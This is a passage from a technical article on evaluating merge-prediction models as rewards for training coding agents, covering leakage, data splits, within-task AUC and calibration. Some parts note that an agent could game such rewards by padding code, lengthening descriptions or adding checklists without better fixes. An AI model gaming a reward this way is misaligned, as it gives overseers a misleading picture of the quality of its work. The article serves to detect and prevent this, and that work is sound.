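The author's position among the project's collaborators also helps predict merges. Fan and colleagues built a network for the 30 days before each request, linking each author to the people assigned to review their work. One of the most useful measures was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's contacts that are linked to each other. As with the number of earlier requests, authors above the median on this measure had more of their work merged in all three projects.

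These patterns carry over from one project to another. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on one of the three projects and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.72, slightly lower than for a model trained and tested on the same project. A developer with little data from a new project could therefore start with a model trained on a different one.

Gousios and colleagues found a different order of importance. In their random forest, recent activity in the edited files ranked first of 16 features, and an author's past merge rate ranked eleventh. One likely reason is that they pooled 291 projects, so features that distinguish projects were more useful for prediction. Fan and colleagues modelled each project separately, which leaves differences between people as the main source of information. They also found that patches to files with a long history of changes were merged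 slightly more often on Eclipse and less often on OpenStack. They suggest that experienced developers tend to edit the most frequently changed files, but that these files also cause more merge conflicts.

### Authors without a history

Newcomers are a useful test because most of their history columns are empty or nearly empty. Both groups of researchers defined a newcomer as someone with fewer than ten earlier requests. Fan and colleagues' original model correctly identified 62% to 64% of the newcomers' requests that were later merged, compared with 88% to 93% for authors in general.

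They tried two remedies. First, they removed the features about the author's experience and network and trained the forest on the rest. Its AUC for newcomers was 0.56 on Eclipse, 0.55 on LibreOffice and 0.67 on OpenStack. This model is the closest in their study to a predictor based on the patch alone, although it still uses the description and file history. The OpenStack figure suggests such features can have some predictive value in some projects.

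Trained only on newcomers' requests, but still with all the features, the model had AUCs of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.73 and recognised 86% to 88% of the merges. So even among people with fewer than ten requests, the features about people improve the predictions a good deal on Eclipse and LibreOffice.

PredCR has an average AUC of 0.787 for newcomers, down from about 0.85 overall. This drop understates the problem, because an AUC for newcomers compares their requests only with one another and doesn't show whether the whole group scores too low. At the normal cut-off, PredCR recognised 89% to 92% of merged requests across all authors, but only 42% of newcomers' merged requests on LibreOffice, 61% on Eclipse and 52% on GerritHub.

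Part of the cause may be that PredCR assigns a merge rate of 0.5 to authors with no recent decided requests. Where 88% of requests are merged, 0.5 looks like a poor record instead of a missing one. Missing history is also a problem for agents. A patch that an agent writes during training has no author history or reviewers, so the developer has to invent these values. Unfavourable values will lower the scores of all the agent's patches, and a senior maintainer's values will raise them.

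### The pattern in 2026

*Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) shows the same pattern in 35,411 pull requests to nf-core projects, of which maintainers merged 92%. With the other facts in its regression held constant, being a member or owner was associated with 18.9 times the odds of a merge, and being an earlier contributor with 7.7 times the odds. For example, if an outsider's request had a 60% chance of being merged (odds of 1.5), a member's or owner's request that was the same on the other facts would have a 97% chance (odds of about 28).

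The study presents these figures as associations, not forecasts, and some of its features arise during review. The roles may also reflect merge outcomes. If they date from May 2026, when the researchers collected the data, anyone whose first request was merged would already count as a contributor.

Merge rates differed widely between bots. Renovate and Dependabot both propose updates to the software a project depends on, but maintainers merged 98% of Renovate's pull requests and 72% of Dependabot's. The regression doesn't show whether Renovate's updates were better or just suited the projects' routines.

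*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that an AI tool made to 113 developers at a large technology company. Its model predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before the editor displays it. The model was right for 97% of the suggestions in the last fifth of the data. Its reported precision and recall imply that developers accepted about a tenth of these, so always predicting "reject" would have been right for about 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the model was right for 92%.

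The share of past suggestions that the developer had accepted was the second most useful input. Without it, accuracy on the full test set fell from 97% to 91%. The most useful input was the editor version, probably because it indicated which version of the AI model had written the suggestion. The acceptance rate describes the person judging the code, so it is closer to PredCR's facts about reviewers than to an author's merge rate.

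None of the model's 12 inputs describes the suggestion it is scoring. Jiang and colleagues tried the suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code, but accepted and rejected suggestions differed too little on either. They point out that the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer intends, doesn't appear in the logs. The model can filter out suggestions at moments when a developer is likely to refuse them, but it would give the same score to ten different suggestions produced at the same moment.

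### Scoring patches from an agent

How much the facts about people and projects distort a reward depends on how developers use the score. If a maintainer with 400 earlier requests had submitted the same fix for the 29 February crash, the row would fall into a different leaf in one tree of the three-tree forest, the one that splits on the number of earlier requests. The weighted share in that leaf might be 0.85 instead of 0.40. The average would then rise from 0.60 to 0.75, and the corrected merge probability from 0.86 to 0.92, although the patch is identical.

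If developers kept only training runs with a merge probability above 0.9, they would keep this patch if the maintainer were listed as its author but discard it if the programmer were. Across thousands of tasks, the filter would favour runs from projects that merge patches readily or with author values that raise the predicted probability. The agent would then train on more examples from those projects, whether or not the patches were better.

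In reinforcement learning, comparing each score with the average for its task removes much of this effect. Suppose the score for patch $i$ is the sum of a part $c$ that depends on the people and the project and a part $p_i$ that depends on the patch. Subtracting the average over the candidates gives

$$(c + p_i) - (c + \bar{p}) = p_i - \bar{p}$$

and $c$ disappears. Tree models are not simple sums, so the context can still affect how much a given difference between patches counts.

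The remaining columns are about the patch and its description, and an agent can easily change some of them without improving the code. On Eclipse, maintainers merged 85% of requests whose descriptions had at least 26 words and 80% of those with shorter descriptions. In the nf-core regression, including a checklist multiplied the odds of a merge by 3.2, and mentioning tests did so by 1.8. A full description or a checklist may be a sign of care in a human author, but an agent rewarded for them could simply write longer descriptions and add a checklist to every request.

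## Predicting merges from the code itself

When an agent writes eight patches for the same crash, the patches differ mainly in their code, and a table of counts leaves out most of that difference. A reward model therefore needs the code as input. Researchers have built code-based predictors since at least 2015, though some published scores overstate how well they work.

### Surprise and conformity

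A simple method measures how closely a patch resembles the code a project already has. It uses a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a name, keyword or symbol) given the tokens before it. A developer trains the model on the project's own files and then computes the cross-entropy of the patch, which is its average surprise per token in bits:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

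Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the patch and $t_i$ is the $i$-th token. Simple models use only the last few tokens as context. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits.

Suppose the programmer fixing the 29 February crash writes a small helper function and calls it in the line `if is_leap(year):`. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

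| Token | `if` | `is_leap` | `(` | `year` | `)` | `:` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Surprise in bits | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 12 bits over six tokens, so $H$ is 2.0. If she had named the function `isLeap` in a project that always separates words with underscores, the name might have a probability of 1/4096, which is 12 bits, and $H$ would rise to 3.3. Passing `month` to the function instead of `year` would be a bug, but $H$ would stay at 2.0 if the model uses only one token of context and `month` is as common as `year` after an opening bracket.

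*Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) used language models to measure how similar contributions were to the code of popular open-source projects. Rejected changes were significantly less similar than accepted ones, and less similar changes were also more likely to be reviewed thoroughly. A statistically significant difference between two groups can still be too small to rank individual patches well, so this result supports using similarity as one input to a predictor but not as a reward on its own.

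They also found that more experienced contributors wrote code closer to the project's style. A surprise score may therefore favour established contributors, even though its only input is code.

Conformity does matter to reviewers. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) found that roughly a third of the code reviews they examined included feedback about coding conventions, and almost a quarter included suggestions about names. At Microsoft, one reviewer asked for better names than `res` and `str` in a class that worked correctly. The researchers' tool, Naturalize, finds surprising names and formatting and suggests more typical ones. They used it to write 18 patches for five open-source projects, which accepted 14 of them.

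However, rewarding low surprise penalises rare names, which Allamanis and colleagues took care to preserve because they often mark unusual functionality. An agent can also lower the average surprise with padding. Adding ten predictable tokens of 1 bit each to the line with `isLeap` brings the total to 30 bits over 16 tokens and reduces $H$ to 1.9, slightly better than the well-named line without padding. Buggy code tends to be more surprising than its repaired version, so the score has some connection to correctness, but it can't distinguish a bug from an unfamiliar solution.

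### Does reading the diff add anything?

A neural network can learn from merge decisions directly, without anyone choosing the features. Nijessen (2017), in *A Case for Deep Learning in Mining Software Repositories*, trained an LSTM, a network that processes tokens in order while updating an internal memory, on about 38,000 Java and 55,000 Ruby pull requests. Half of them were merged, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One version took only the diff as input and another also took the title and description. For comparison, Nijessen trained a random forest on counts from the same material, such as files changed and description length, and another on 40 features that included facts about the author and the project. The table shows the share of test requests that each model classified correctly:

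| Test requests | Diff | Diff, title and description | Counts from the same material | All 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Java | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random, Ruby | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Later in time, Java | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Later in time, Ruby | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Other projects, Java | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Other projects, Ruby | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

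Networks trained on the text of the diff did two to four percentage points better than models that used only counts taken from it, but one point worse on projects absent from the training data. A model using the full feature table did 10 to 15 points better than the best network. This is weak evidence against using the code itself, because the hardware limited the network to the first 150 tokens of each diff, and the average Java diff had more than 32,000.

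### Networks that compare old and new code

DACE, published in 2019, classifies hunks, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. It turns the old and new versions of a hunk into two lists of numbers and extracts features from the pair. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025), a survey of 24 publications, reports that DACE's data contained 35,640 hunks from six Apache projects, of which reviewers rejected only 769. DACE reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.48.

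The F1 of 0.48 is presumably for rejected hunks, because a model that accepted everything would have an F1 of about 0.99 for accepted ones. Only 2% of hunks are rejected, so 0.48 is much better than chance.

The AUC of 0.83 is far above the 0.53 to 0.57 that Fan and colleagues got from counts of lines and files, but part of the gap may come from how DACE was tested. Its evaluation used cross-validation, in which a model trains on nine tenths of the data and is tested on the remaining tenth, ten times over. Heumüller and Ortmeier found no details of how the evaluation kept related code apart. If the split was random, the test data may have included new versions of functions that the network had trained on.

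Maintainers merge or reject a whole request, and one bad hunk can be enough for them to reject it. DeepReview, also from 2019, therefore combines all the hunks of a request before classifying it. On about 29,000 accepted and 630 rejected examples from similar projects, it had an AUC of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.45.

*Turn Tree into Graph* (2022) also treats review as a yes-or-no problem but represents code by its syntax tree, a diagram of how statements and expressions nest. Its model, SimAST-GCN, subtracts the representation of the old code from that of the new. On a dataset of about 110,000 changes from nine GitHub projects, it classified 81% of test examples correctly, with an F1 of 0.88, and beat DACE by more than three points. But accuracy and F1 both depend heavily on the base rate. The share of unmerged changes ranged from 6% to 91% between projects, so a model trained on pooled data could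 do well by recognising which project a change came from.

### Predicting comments instead of merges

*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) introduced CodeReviewer, a widely used model. The paper defines "code change quality estimation" as predicting from a diff whether a change is good and ready to be accepted, but its labels record whether the piece of code drew a review comment. CodeReviewer was first trained on unlabelled diffs, for example by restoring hidden marks that show which lines were added, deleted or kept. It was then trained to estimate quality on about 328,000 labelled examples, half of them with comments.

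On the test data, its precision for commented pieces was 0.79, its recall was 0.66 and its F1 was 0.72. LLaMA-Reviewer, a fine-tuned general language model with 6.7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.70 in 2023.

To test how much of this ability requires understanding code, Heumüller and Ortmeier trained a decision tree on six numbers, including the length of the patch, the number of added lines and the share of tokens that are `if`. Training and testing took about ten seconds on a laptop. The tree classified 69% of the pieces correctly, compared with 74% for CodeReviewer and 67% for CodeT5, another pre-trained network. Its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that always predicting a comment gives on balanced data. CodeReviewer evidently learned something beyond size and complexity, though perhaps only a little.

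The balanced data also make the precision look too high. In the original data, pieces without comments were two to three times as common as pieces with them. CodeReviewer's scores imply that it flags about 66 of every 100 commented pieces and 18 of every 100 uncommented ones. If those rates stay the same, its precision depends on the mix:

| Uncommented pieces for every 100 commented | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
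|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 18 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 66 | 54 | 0.55 |
| 900 | 66 | 161 | 0.29 |

The AUC would be the same in all three rows, so anyone who wants to discard bad patches at a fixed threshold should also check precision on a realistic mix of good and bad patches.

Hellendoorn, Tsay and colleagues had already tried the task on such a mix in *Towards Automating Code Review at Scale* (2021). They collected 178,127 pull requests from 245 projects and kept up to 16 pieces of each diff, with up to 1,024 tokens per piece. Their network processed each piece separately, then compared the pieces within a request to predict which ones would draw a comment. Only about 10% of the pieces had drawn one. None of the models reached a precision of 50%, even when they flagged only the pieces they were most confident about, though their precision was still up to five times that of picking pieces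 at random.

Bigger networks hardly helped, and the smallest did best on projects missing from the training data. Accuracy on held-out data usually stopped improving within about one pass through the training set. Hellendoorn and colleagues suspect that much of the label is close to random. Some of the variation may depend on who reviews the code, and a model could learn that part from facts about the reviewer. Some may depend on the order in which people read files or how well they are concentrating that day. Heumüller and Ortmeier cite research showing that the number of comments a file receives depends on its place in the usual alphabetical list.

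Review comments are also an unreliable sign of bad code. In the data of Hellendoorn and colleagues, 23% of comments led to no change, and in some cases the author promised a change and never made it. A lack of comments may mean that a reviewer approved the code or that nobody read it closely. An agent rewarded for avoiding comments would probably learn to write short, simple patches, since the six numbers in the decision tree already predict comments fairly well. That would be an improvement for many tasks, but the agent could also shorten a fix by leaving out a necessary check.

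### Discussions reveal the outcome

Joshi and Kahani (2024), in *Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning in GitHub Pull Request Outcome Predictions*, used reinforcement learning to train merge predictors. They rewarded the predictor for good forecasts, rather than a coding agent for good patches, and designed the reward to compensate for the imbalance between merged and rejected pull requests. One version of the predictor used 72 features of a pull request. The other used only the discussion and could follow a review through several stages.

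They measured the results with the G-mean, the square root of the product of the recall for merged requests and the recall for rejected ones. A model that recognises 90% of merges and 76% of rejections has a G-mean of 0.83, and one that always predicts "merge" has a G-mean of zero. The version with 72 features reached 0.83 and the version with discussions 0.88. Both did better than random forests and boosted trees, especially at predicting rejections.

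It isn't surprising that discussions predict merges so well, since by the end of a review somebody may have written "looks good to me" or "closing in favour of another fix". The output of a model given this text largely reflects a decision already made. A patch an agent has just written has no discussion. If a developer left that input empty, the model would score every candidate from the same blank text. If the developer asked a language model to write a review of each patch, the score would depend on the quality of those reviews, and a G-mean measured on human discussions would no longer apply. Any of the 72 features that arise during review would cause the same problem.

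### Asking a large language model

Feature tables are still in use. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses only facts available at submission and reports a strong F1 for acceptance but only a moderate AUC. The most useful inputs were the pull request's text, metadata and basic structure. The paper describes the models as suitable for sorting a queue but not for accepting or rejecting requests automatically.

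*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) compares a feature table with language models on 1,130 security-related pull requests by coding agents, 38.5% of which maintainers rejected. All the models had to work from the title and description, apart from the feature models, which also had the agent's identity. The smallest language model, DistilBERT, was fine-tuned on the outcomes, while GPT-4o-mini only received instructions and, in one version, four examples. The last two rows are not from the study but follow from the 38.3% of test requests that were rejected:

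| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 for rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on features | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Random forest on features | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| fastText, trained on the text | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the text | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, four examples | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Always "rejected" | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Always "merged" | 0.62 | 0 |

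Training on past outcomes helped here. GPT-4o-mini recognised only about a fifth of the rejections and was less accurate than always answering "merged". But it is an old, small model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Even the trained models may have learned something other than quality. Maintainers merged 87% of the requests from OpenAI Codex but only about half of those from GitHub Copilot and Devin. The median description had 42 words for Codex and 336 for Copilot, so a text model could predict part of the outcome by recognising which agent wrote the description.

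Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the programming language Lean, allows a better test of whether language models can judge code. Lean checks every proof automatically, so a pull request that builds is already formally correct. Reviewers then decide whether it has the right level of generality, follows the library's conventions and fits with the existing code. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) collected 15,895 versions of pull requests that had passed the build checks. It labelled a version "ready" if Mathlib accepted it, and "not ready" if its author later revised it or the request was never merged. It removed all review comments.

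They gave each system the diff and summaries of Mathlib's style guides, then added automated diagnostics, and finally the title and description. The coding agents could also inspect the repository, but not its history or the web, where they could have looked up the outcome. These are the AUCs:

| System | Diff and style guides | With diagnostics | With title and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
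| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The two models without access to the repository mostly performed at chance. The agents did better, although on a smaller sample of 1,000 versions, and more context didn't improve their ranking. Claude Code often ran out of time and gave a usable answer for only about half of the versions, so its figures are also less certain. With all the context, Codex correctly identified 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of those that weren't ready. It would be a poor filter at its own threshold, though best-of-n selection depends on the ranking, not the threshold.

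An AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 is higher than Fan and colleagues got from counts of code, and it required no information about the author. But the projects and labels are too different for a direct comparison, and Xie and colleagues did not train a feature-based model on their data. A decision tree using only the size of the diff might do as well. They also didn't have Mathlib's experts attempt the task, so it is unclear how accurately even a perfect reader of code could predict merges. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged, which suggests that the highest achievable AUC is well below 1.

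Language models also bring a new form of leakage. Mathlib is public, and a model trained on the finished library might recognise an accepted version without judging it. This would normally raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low. Developers of a stronger predictor should rule it out by testing on pull requests decided after the model's training cutoff.

The most relevant test for a reward model used 3,687 pairs, each containing an earlier version of a merged request and the version Mathlib accepted. The author, project and task are the same within each pair, as in best-of-n selection. DeepSeek scored the accepted version higher in 38% of pairs when it had only the diff and style guides, counting ties as half, and in about 52% when it had diagnostics. Qwen stayed between 49% and 51%. The agents' sample had too few pairs for this test.

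None of the systems had been trained to predict these decisions, and the security study suggests that training could help. Xie and colleagues propose training a reward model on the pairs to prefer the accepted version. Verifiers learn from test results, so they can't supply this comparison when both versions pass. But the reward model could learn to prefer whichever diff has more of the documentation and tests that reviewers ask for. A developer can check for this by measuring how often the accepted diff is the longer one, and by testing the trained model separately on pairs where it is the shorter.

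## Testing the predictor before using it as a reward

A merge predictor can have good published results and still fail to identify the better of two patches. A few checks can reveal this before anyone trains an agent on the scores. The easiest requires only the base rate, which is the share of pull requests that are merged.

### Comparing with a constant answer

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya and colleagues (2026) predicted outcomes for requests from AIDev, a public dataset that consists mostly of agents' work. Maintainers had merged 91.8% of the requests they used. These are three of their results:

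| Predictor | F1 for merges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.676 |
| Always "merged" | 0.957 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 0.617 |

The random forest has the highest F1, but it beats always predicting a merge by only 0.001. Its precision and recall imply that it identified about three of the 82 unmerged requests in every 1,000. Always predicting a merge also has a much higher F1 than logistic regression, although its AUC is lower. The paper's abstract reports only the F1.

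When Pansuriya and colleagues used equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.609, so some of the original AUC may have come from telling people and agents apart. For logistic regression, F1 rose from 0.866 to 0.932 while AUC fell from 0.617 to 0.571. They describe this as a substantial improvement, but the lower AUC makes the predictor worse as a reward model.

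A second baseline should use length alone. In the random forest, the lengths of the description and title ranked above most measures of the change itself, so a model with only those two numbers might do nearly as well. The study tested a simple rule with thresholds on description length and the number of changed files, and its AUC was 0.50. But a yes-or-no rule discards most of the ordering, so ranking requests by length would be a fairer comparison.

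### Removing what nobody knew at submission

Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?*, studied 483,988 pull requests to 4,218 popular packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They trained a random forest with 14 features to predict whether maintainers would merge a request within 30 days. Three of the features change after submission: the number of discussion comments, the number of code review comments, and the request's age.

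Age was the most important feature. It measured the time until the request closed, up to a limit of 30 days, so it revealed that any request still open at the limit had not been merged in time.

Dey and Mockus tested the model with and without the three features. They first split all the requests at random, using 70% for training. Then they took a single package, a web-design toolkit called Bootstrap, and trained on its requests up to the end of 2016 and tested on later ones. The AUCs were as follows:

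| Test | All 14 features | Without the three that change |
|---|---|---|
| All packages, random split | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Bootstrap, trained on the past and tested on the future | 0.94 | 0.77 |

With all 14 features, the model seems to predict the future almost as well as it predicts a random sample. Testing on later data does not expose this kind of leakage, because the later requests have comment counts and closing times too. Only the second column shows how hard the forecast is. The fall from 0.89 to 0.77 isn't due to time alone, since a model for one package has less training data and can't gain from differences between packages. (The drop from Gousios and colleagues' 0.94 to Fan and colleagues' 0.73 also mixes several causes.)

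Some leaks are harder to spot. GitHub lists each author's association with a project, such as "member" or "contributor", and this was one of the strongest predictors in an early version of the model. Dey and Mockus removed it when they noticed that nobody's association seemed to change. Authors who had become contributors to Bootstrap appeared as contributors even on their first pull request, which suggests that GitHub updates old records.

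Leakage is still a problem in recent work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, also used AIDev and reported an AUC of 0.960 for agents' pull requests. Their 64 features include 26 about reviews and discussion, and another that records whether the person who submitted the request also merged it. That last feature multiplied the odds of a merge by about 5,400. Such features are legitimate for explaining past decisions, which was their aim, but the 0.960 does not measure how well a predictor could score a new patch.

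To check for leakage, a developer can determine what value each feature would have had when the pull request was opened. If the records don't show that value, the feature should be removed. A feature also deserves a closer look if removing it alone causes a sharp drop in AUC.

### Splitting by time, project and author

A random split, such as the one Gousios and colleagues used, shows only how well a model predicts merges drawn from the same record as its training data. Other splits better match how developers would use a reward model.

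In a split by time, the developer trains the predictor on requests from before a certain date and tests it on later ones. The training labels must also have been known by that date. If the label is "merged within 30 days" and the cut-off is 31 December, a request from 20 December has no label yet, so the developer should leave it out of the training set.

Splitting the data by project puts all of a project's pull requests in either the training set or the test set, so the test measures whether the model can judge code in a repository it has never seen. Splitting by author keeps each author's requests together in the same way, which prevents the model from scoring well on the test set by remembering whose work usually gets merged.

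Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, show how much the choice can matter. They predicted which agent requests would attract the most reviews and comments, which is a different task from predicting merges but raises the same problems. These are the AUCs of their full model and of a baseline that used only the number of changed lines:

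| Split | Size only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| By time | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| By project | 0.65 | 0.83 |

On the split by time, the full model barely beats ranking requests by line count. Its lead is much larger on unfamiliar projects, though both scores are lower there. The line-count ranking falls from 0.933 to 0.65, probably because the two test sets contain different mixes of projects and agents. A failure to generalise is less likely, since this ranking has almost nothing to learn from training data. AUCs from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and every baseline should be run on the same requests as the model.

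Merge rates differ between coding agents, so a predictor tested on pull requests from several agents can raise its AUC just by identifying which agent wrote the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for pull requests by Claude and 73.5% for those by Codex. The AUC can also vary widely from agent to agent. In the data of Yoshioka and colleagues, it was 0.997 for Codex, which wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, but 0.775 for GitHub Copilot.

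A developer can combine the splits by testing on later pull requests from projects and an agent not in the training data. This leaves fewer test examples, but it matches the conditions in which a reward model will be used to train a new agent.

### Ranking patches for the same task

Even a perfect split leaves the most important problem for a reward model. Take two projects with 100 requests each, one that merges 90% of them and one that merges 50%. A model that knows only which project a request belongs to gives every request in the first a score of 0.9 and every request in the second a score of 0.5. There are 140 merged and 60 unmerged requests, which make 8,400 pairs:

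| Merged request is from | Unmerged request is from | Pairs | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% project | 50% project | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | right |
| 50% project | 90% project | 50 × 10 = 500 | wrong |
| either project | the same project | 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 | tie |

With ties counted as half, the AUC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or 0.74. That is about what Fan and colleagues got from 34 features, but this model can't rank two patches for the same issue because it always gives them the same score.

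The problem grows with the number of tasks. Suppose an agent writes eight patches for each of 500 issues, and half the patches for each issue are good. There are 4 million pairs of a good and a bad patch, but in only 8,000 of them (0.2%) are both patches for the same issue. Best-of-n selection depends entirely on those 8,000 pairs, but they can change the overall AUC by at most 0.002.

Real data show the same effect. Islam and colleagues trained a version of PredCR using only three facts about each project: how busy it was, how many requests each author sent, and what share of requests it had recently merged. The AUC was 0.51 on LibreOffice (only 4 sub-projects), but 0.58 on Eclipse (64 sub-projects) and 0.66 on GerritHub (48 sub-projects).

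Knowing the task can be even more informative than knowing the project. For *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) collected 3,180 pull requests that GitHub Copilot had opened in response to issues, which are written descriptions of bugs or desired features. A language model rated each issue on 32 criteria, such as whether the task was small enough for a single change. A random forest then predicted whether maintainers would merge Copilot's patch, using the ratings, the length of the issue and its discussion, and the project's history. It reached a median AUC of 0.72 without any information about the patch. With only the lengths, comment counts and project history, it still reached 0.688.

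Some of that 0.72 may come from recognising projects, since Sayagh did not split the data by project. The issue may also reveal how hard the task is. Issues with a well-defined scope had a merge rate 16 percentage points higher than the rest. A model that reads both the issue and the patch could therefore reach 0.72 by judging the issue and ignoring the code. A developer can test for this by training a second model without the patch and measuring how much worse it does.

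A more direct solution is to compute the AUC separately for each task and average the results. Online advertisers have used this method for years, because they need to choose among ads for one person rather than find the people who click most. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) calls it group AUC. For coding tasks, it is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\text{AUC}_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

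where $\text{AUC}_t$ is the AUC among the patches for task $t$ and $w_t$ is the number of those patches. Tasks for which all the patches are good or all are bad have no pairs to compare, so they drop out. The project-only model has a within-task AUC of exactly 0.5, and so does Sayagh's. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting purchases after ad clicks, describes group AUC as the main criterion in its authors' production system because it matches live performance better than the ordinary AUC.

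Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that an overall correlation can overstate how well a judge picks the best answer to a prompt. A language model scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. Picking the highest-scored answer achieved just 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. One cause was that the scores were too coarse, which left 67% of comparisons tied. The share of ties is worth reporting for a merge predictor too, since tree models often give similar patches identical scores.

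Wang and colleagues trained two critics of coding agents on merge labels, and also trained the second to predict behaviours such as skipping tests. Both had an AUC of 0.64 on SWE-bench runs. But when choosing one of eight runs for each task, the first picked a successful run 57.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. The second did so 72.1% of the time. These figures cover the 148 tasks with both successful and failed runs, so the critics differed by about 22 tasks.

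Comparisons between tasks matter when developers use the scores to filter training data from many tasks at once. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on six reward models for chatbots. They subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, which leaves best-of-n selection unchanged, and kept the answers with the highest scores overall. On a scale from 0 to 4, these answers were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than those chosen with the original scores.

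In their data, the differences between prompts partly reflected answer quality, but with a merge predictor they may instead reflect how readily a project merges requests. A developer who plans to filter should therefore also check the selected patches directly, for example by having reviewers rate a sample from several projects.

### Checking the probabilities

A predictor is calibrated if its scores match how often things happen, so that maintainers merge about 80% of the requests with a score of 0.8. To check this, a developer sorts the test requests into groups by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that was merged. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests:

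| Score | Requests | Average score | Share merged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Above 0.9 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The share merged rises from row to row, so the scores are somewhat useful for ranking requests. But the model is overconfident at the top. A developer who kept only patches with scores above 0.9 might expect 95% of them to be acceptable but would get 70%. From the third row to the fourth, the reward rises by 0.14, but only 4 more requests per 100 are merged. The gaps in the first two rows could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 requests and 7 for 200.

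The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests. In this table it is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.16.

Some papers use the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a merge and 0 otherwise). Yoshioka and colleagues obtained 0.073 for agents' requests and concluded that their model was well calibrated. However, the Brier score also depends on the base rate, so a low score should be compared with that of a constant forecast on the same data. If maintainers merge 91.8% of requests, as in the data of Pansuriya and colleagues, always forecasting 0.918 gives a Brier score of 0.075.

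Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. In the example with two projects, the model that knows only the project is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every request in a project the same score. A model that gives all 200 requests a score of 0.7 also appears perfectly calibrated if the developer checks only the total, but its scores are 20 points too low for one project and 20 points too high for the other. Making a separate table for each large project and each agent helps reveal such errors.

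Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found signs that calibration matters in reinforcement learning. They compared two reward models for coding agents, both trained on test results instead of merges. The two models raised an agent's success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when used to select among its runs. But when they used each model as the reward in training, one agent improved steadily, while the other's training became unstable and collapsed. The reward model behind the steady improvement had about one third of the other's calibration error, but its AUC was also 0.095 higher, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

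Like class weights, the mix of training examples can distort calibration while barely changing the ranking. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successful to failed runs from 2:1 to 1:8, the calibration error for one agent rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while the AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. Changes over time can have a similar effect. For Bootstrap, the share of requests accepted within a month shifted by 16 percentage points between the training and test years.

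Calibration is usually easy to fix. A developer can fit a rising curve from scores to observed merge rates on a separate set of recent requests, then use it to adjust every score. If the curve has no flat sections, this leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't fix a model that ranks patches badly.

### A short acceptance test

These checks can be combined into one test, to be run before the predictor influences any training:

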